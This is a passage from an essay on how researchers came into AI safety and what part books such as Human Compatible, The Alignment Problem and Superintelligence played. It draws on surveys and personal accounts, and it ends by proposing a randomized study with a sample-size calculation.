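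Surveys by training programmes reach newcomers, but ask what they need next rather than what brought them to the field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 respondents to a survey by AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that Richard Ngo designed. Most planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship next, and many wanted to read more. In an early 2021 survey by the organisation AI Safety Support, academics were more interested in reading lists and overviews of the field than people in industry were. In a comment on the analysis, another organiser described a survey that asked 70 people, in effect, "what converted you", but offered to share the results only privately.

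### What machine learning researchers prefer to read

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to randomly chosen authors from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three major machine learning conferences. The 28 participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

A series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked first on the three ratings combined. A recorded talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Russell. Participants tended to dislike the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which Gates and Burns knew to be popular among effective altruists. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they objected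 to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

Russell's middle ranking is the closest thing to a rating of either book by working researchers. It is surprisingly modest given his standing in AI, though a short piece can't show how researchers would respond to a whole book. If they have the same preferences in books, *The Alignment Problem* should suit them better than *Human Compatible*, because it reports experiments and interviews, while Russell often relies on thought experiments.

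A high rating may also have little to do with whether a reading changed someone's mind. People who discussed the results online pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly mentions existential risk until its last post, so it may have been rated highest partly because it avoids the claims that researchers dispute. When participants rated Gates's talk, they knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although their written comments suggest that they felt free to criticise. The sample was also small. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 28 people would have a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{28} \approx 0.28$, and its 95% confidence interval would extend more than half a point in each direction.

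Such readers can learn something from an introduction. In another survey, only 21 per cent of AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the general idea behind Russell's coffee robot. The experts who worried least about AI were the least familiar with such concepts. Learning about these concepts may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

### Researchers who started before the books

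Around 2022 an interviewer asked eleven people in and around AI safety how they had entered the field. Three said that *Superintelligence* had been particularly important in their decision, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. In the write-up, the interviewer suggests *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* as more up-to-date books for newcomers, but this is a recommendation, not a report of what the interviewees had read.

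Alex Turner's path is the easiest to put dates on. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2017, during an AI doctorate unrelated to safety, and it convinced him that the problem was serious. He then taught himself a lot of mathematics from a research guide, got to know people in the field and joined CHAI's internship programme in 2018. Afterwards, he changed his research topic and his supervisor. The book passes both tests in his case, because he read it near the start and later changed his work.

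*Human Compatible* couldn't have done this for him because Russell had not yet published it, but Russell's centre, CHAI, was part of his path. Stephen Casper, who moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading *Superintelligence*, also took an internship at CHAI. Gates, who was studying neuroscience at Berkeley, came to CHAI through an interest in computational models of the mind and first encountered AI safety there. Russell influenced at least these three people through an institution that offered work and colleagues.

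Ethan Perez was already doing machine learning research when he became more interested in safety, particularly after reading the technical paper "AI Safety via Debate". With his training, he didn't need a popular book to explain the field.

### The physicist who came back

*The Alignment Problem* has a clearer role in one physicist's account. The physicist first read *Superintelligence* as an undergraduate in 2016 and thought it brilliant and important, but saw no way for a theoretical physicist to work on the problem. In 2019, at the end of their first year of graduate school, they began reading the rationality forum LessWrong and moved to a supervisor who was switching from particle physics to machine learning. By 2021 they had written roughly five papers and had just read *The Alignment Problem*, which revived their interest.

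Alignment appealed to this reader partly because it now had immediate uses in fairness, trust and interpretability. Christian hoped that present harms would lead readers towards the larger problem, but this reader had started with it five years earlier. The link to present-day systems made alignment look like something a person with machine learning skills could work on.

The physicist then moved towards AI safety. When the account was written, probably in 2022, the physicist called it a main interest, was studying deep reinforcement learning and was recruiting people for a reading group at the University of Florida. But the physicist was still finishing a doctorate and looking for a first safety project, and so had not yet started safety research. It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to the second book. The physicist felt unable to help when reading *Superintelligence*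 in 2016, but by 2021 had five papers and a supervisor in the field. *Superintelligence* might have had the same effect if the physicist had read it second.

### The learner who read everything

*AGI Safety & Alignment* (2022), the notes for a talk given that March, shows that its writer read both books early on. The writer had been working through machine learning tutorials, lost momentum towards the end of 2021 and turned to general reading, starting with Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and then Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The writer then read Singer's *The Life You Can Save* and was surprised to find AI among the priorities of effective altruism.

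Effective altruists recommended reading any one of *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* for an overview. The writer read all three and said *The Alignment Problem* "really resonated with me". The writer had planned to devote the whole talk to it but decided it covered too much for one session.

The summary of *Human Compatible* is mostly accurate but makes one important mistake. It gives a beneficial machine's main objective as learning human preferences, whereas Russell's first principle is that the machine should *realise* them. A robot whose only objective was to learn what someone likes could keep studying them without ever bringing them a coffee. The mistake is easy to make because so much of the book is about learning preferences, but a newcomer who went on to the papers would soon have to correct it.

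This reader had already begun technical study and was just becoming interested in safety when they read the books. At the end of the talk, they are still trying to understand how they ended up in "this black hole". The talk shows strong interest but no change of work. The reader preferred Christian's book, but they read six books in a few months, so it is impossible to say what else any one of them contributed.

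### The data scientist who stayed unpersuaded

A data scientist in Finland gave a much longer account in 2022. She had a master's degree in computer science, had worked on language technology since 2018 and helped run the country's effective altruism group. Friends there kept telling her that AI was a threat to humanity. In 2019 she tried "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that Christian admired, and thought it listed obvious good practices that industry would follow anyway. She also gave up on *Superintelligence*.

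One reader finished Bostrom's book in 2021 and took AI risk less seriously afterward. She found its explanation of why simple safeguards fail useful, but was put off by a proposal that involved approximating the values of AI systems built by aliens elsewhere in a multiverse.

She liked *Human Compatible* far more. She found its technical parts credible, noticing that "the equations were actually math", and approved of its examples from existing technology, such as recommendation algorithms. The book persuaded her that people could do meaningful work on AI safety, and she considered reading Russell's papers next. But the work still seemed very far from anything she knew how to do, and progress seemed to need many leaps first.

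Then she took AGI Safety Fundamentals. The readings seemed to her either trivially true or irrelevant, and in discussions she acted as if she found the subject easier to believe in than she did. By the end, she could explain why a very intelligent machine would not automatically adopt human values, and could criticize her own university's online course for suggesting otherwise. She still hadn't decided whether AI safety should be a priority, and had not changed jobs. She planned to read *The Alignment Problem*, mainly to finish the three books that people usually recommend.

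Her case suggests that hearing the argument from someone credible is not always enough for people with the right skills. A friend of hers, an algorithms researcher, had read Bostrom and Russell and reacted in much the same way. He thought Russell was "clearly not a madman", but still found the subject too strange and stayed out of it.

Ngo replied to her account online that he found neither *Superintelligence* nor *Human Compatible* very persuasive. He thought Russell was good at rebutting bad objections but spent only a couple of pages on the core of the problem and did not connect it well to ordinary machine learning. He designed the course mainly because he was frustrated by how badly the field explained itself to machine learning practitioners. His criticisms make it less likely that he left Russell's book out only because of its length.

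Another participant in the discussion attributed the disagreement to different forecasts, since Ngo expected neural networks to lead to general AI and Russell expected something else to. That can't explain the data scientist's doubts, because even before reading Russell's book she agreed with him that deep learning alone would not be enough.

### A newcomer in 2023 who mentions neither book

By 2023, newcomers could find introductions to alignment other than these two books. *My thoughts on AI and personal future plan* is by someone who began studying AI safety that May and decided within about four months to become a research engineer in the field. The post cites Toby Ord's *The Precipice* on the size of the risk, and Paul Christiano's definition of alignment and his map of the field. It mentions neither Russell's book nor Christian's.

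The writer's reasons also date from after the two books. One is that developers spend far more computing power on training a language model to predict text than on teaching it to be helpful, so it might form unwanted tendencies early on. Another is that users can still get trained chatbots to misbehave. The writer leaned towards inner alignment, the problem Rohin Shah found missing from *Human Compatible*. Either book may have influenced the writer without being mentioned, but a newcomer could now explain a decision to enter the field without referring to them.

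### Why the accounts mislead

Surveys of how people became researchers usually leave out those who read the same books and did something else. Rose acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's survey consists mainly of success stories. Some of the missing people appear in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, a set of interviews with sceptics in the effective altruism movement, which shows that people can read about the problem at length and remain unconvinced. Ninety per cent of them had spent at least ten hours on the subject, 40 per cent had spent a hundred or more, and a quarter worked professionally with AI.

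The order of events can also mislead. When the data scientist asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always thought AI was important. Someone with that interest may read a book early on and later change careers, but the interest could have led to both.

Memory is another problem, because well-known titles are easy to name. On the course, the data scientist asked people who had worked in machine learning before turning to safety what had convinced them, and all three who answered mentioned *Superintelligence*. She had left out another participant because they had come to safety first. That participant later said they had also read and liked the book but had never mentioned it. The data scientist replied that she might have counted them as a fourth if she had known this and known about their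 academic experience of AI, unless the book had not really influenced them. It would be easy to count someone as influenced by the book when they had only read and liked it.

Open Philanthropy found something similar when it checked 50 of its respondents in detail. In the open question, about 20 per cent had named one organisation, work or discussion group as a top factor, but they ranked a different one above it after seeing the list of 34. Rose suspects that when people are asked whether something helped them, they sometimes answer whether they like it. People would probably credit Russell's and Christian's books with more influence if a survey showed them the covers than if they had to recall the books themselves.

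### A study that would settle it

A randomized experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers could recruit machine learning students who had read neither book and assign each of them *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* or a popular science book on another subject. They would record the students' plans beforehand and follow them for three years, counting actions such as joining a safety course, starting a project or publishing a paper. A fourth group could spend the same number of hours on short course readings, since these are the most likely alternative to a book.

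Earlier experiments have measured opinions, which are much quicker to collect than data on careers. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) compared several introductory texts on AI risk and questioned readers again a month later. The write-up tentatively favours the *Wait But Why* text but warns that the differences may be noise. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts polled Americans about arguments for AI risk, found the results very confusing and ended up running the poll four times. A study of careers would take years and need many more people, because few readers of any book change their work.

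Suppose 2 per cent of the students in the comparison group would take a first step into safety research anyway, and a book doubles this to 4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

students, where $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.04$. This comes to roughly 1,140. If only half the students read the book they receive, the rate in their group rises to just 3 per cent, and each group needs about 3,800. Telling the two books apart would take more still, because the difference between them is probably smaller than the difference between either one and nothing.

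More cheaply, training programmes could ask every applicant what they had read, in which month, and what work they were then planning to do. The programmes would have to keep the answers of people they rejected and people who dropped out, and contact all of them again later. Established researchers might also cooperate, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on answers from about 125 of them. A comparison with machine learning engineers of similar age and training would show whether the researchers had been more likely to read either book before they entered the field, though it could not rule out that they were already more interested in the subject. But the applicants would at least have reported and dated their reading before they knew how their careers would turn out.
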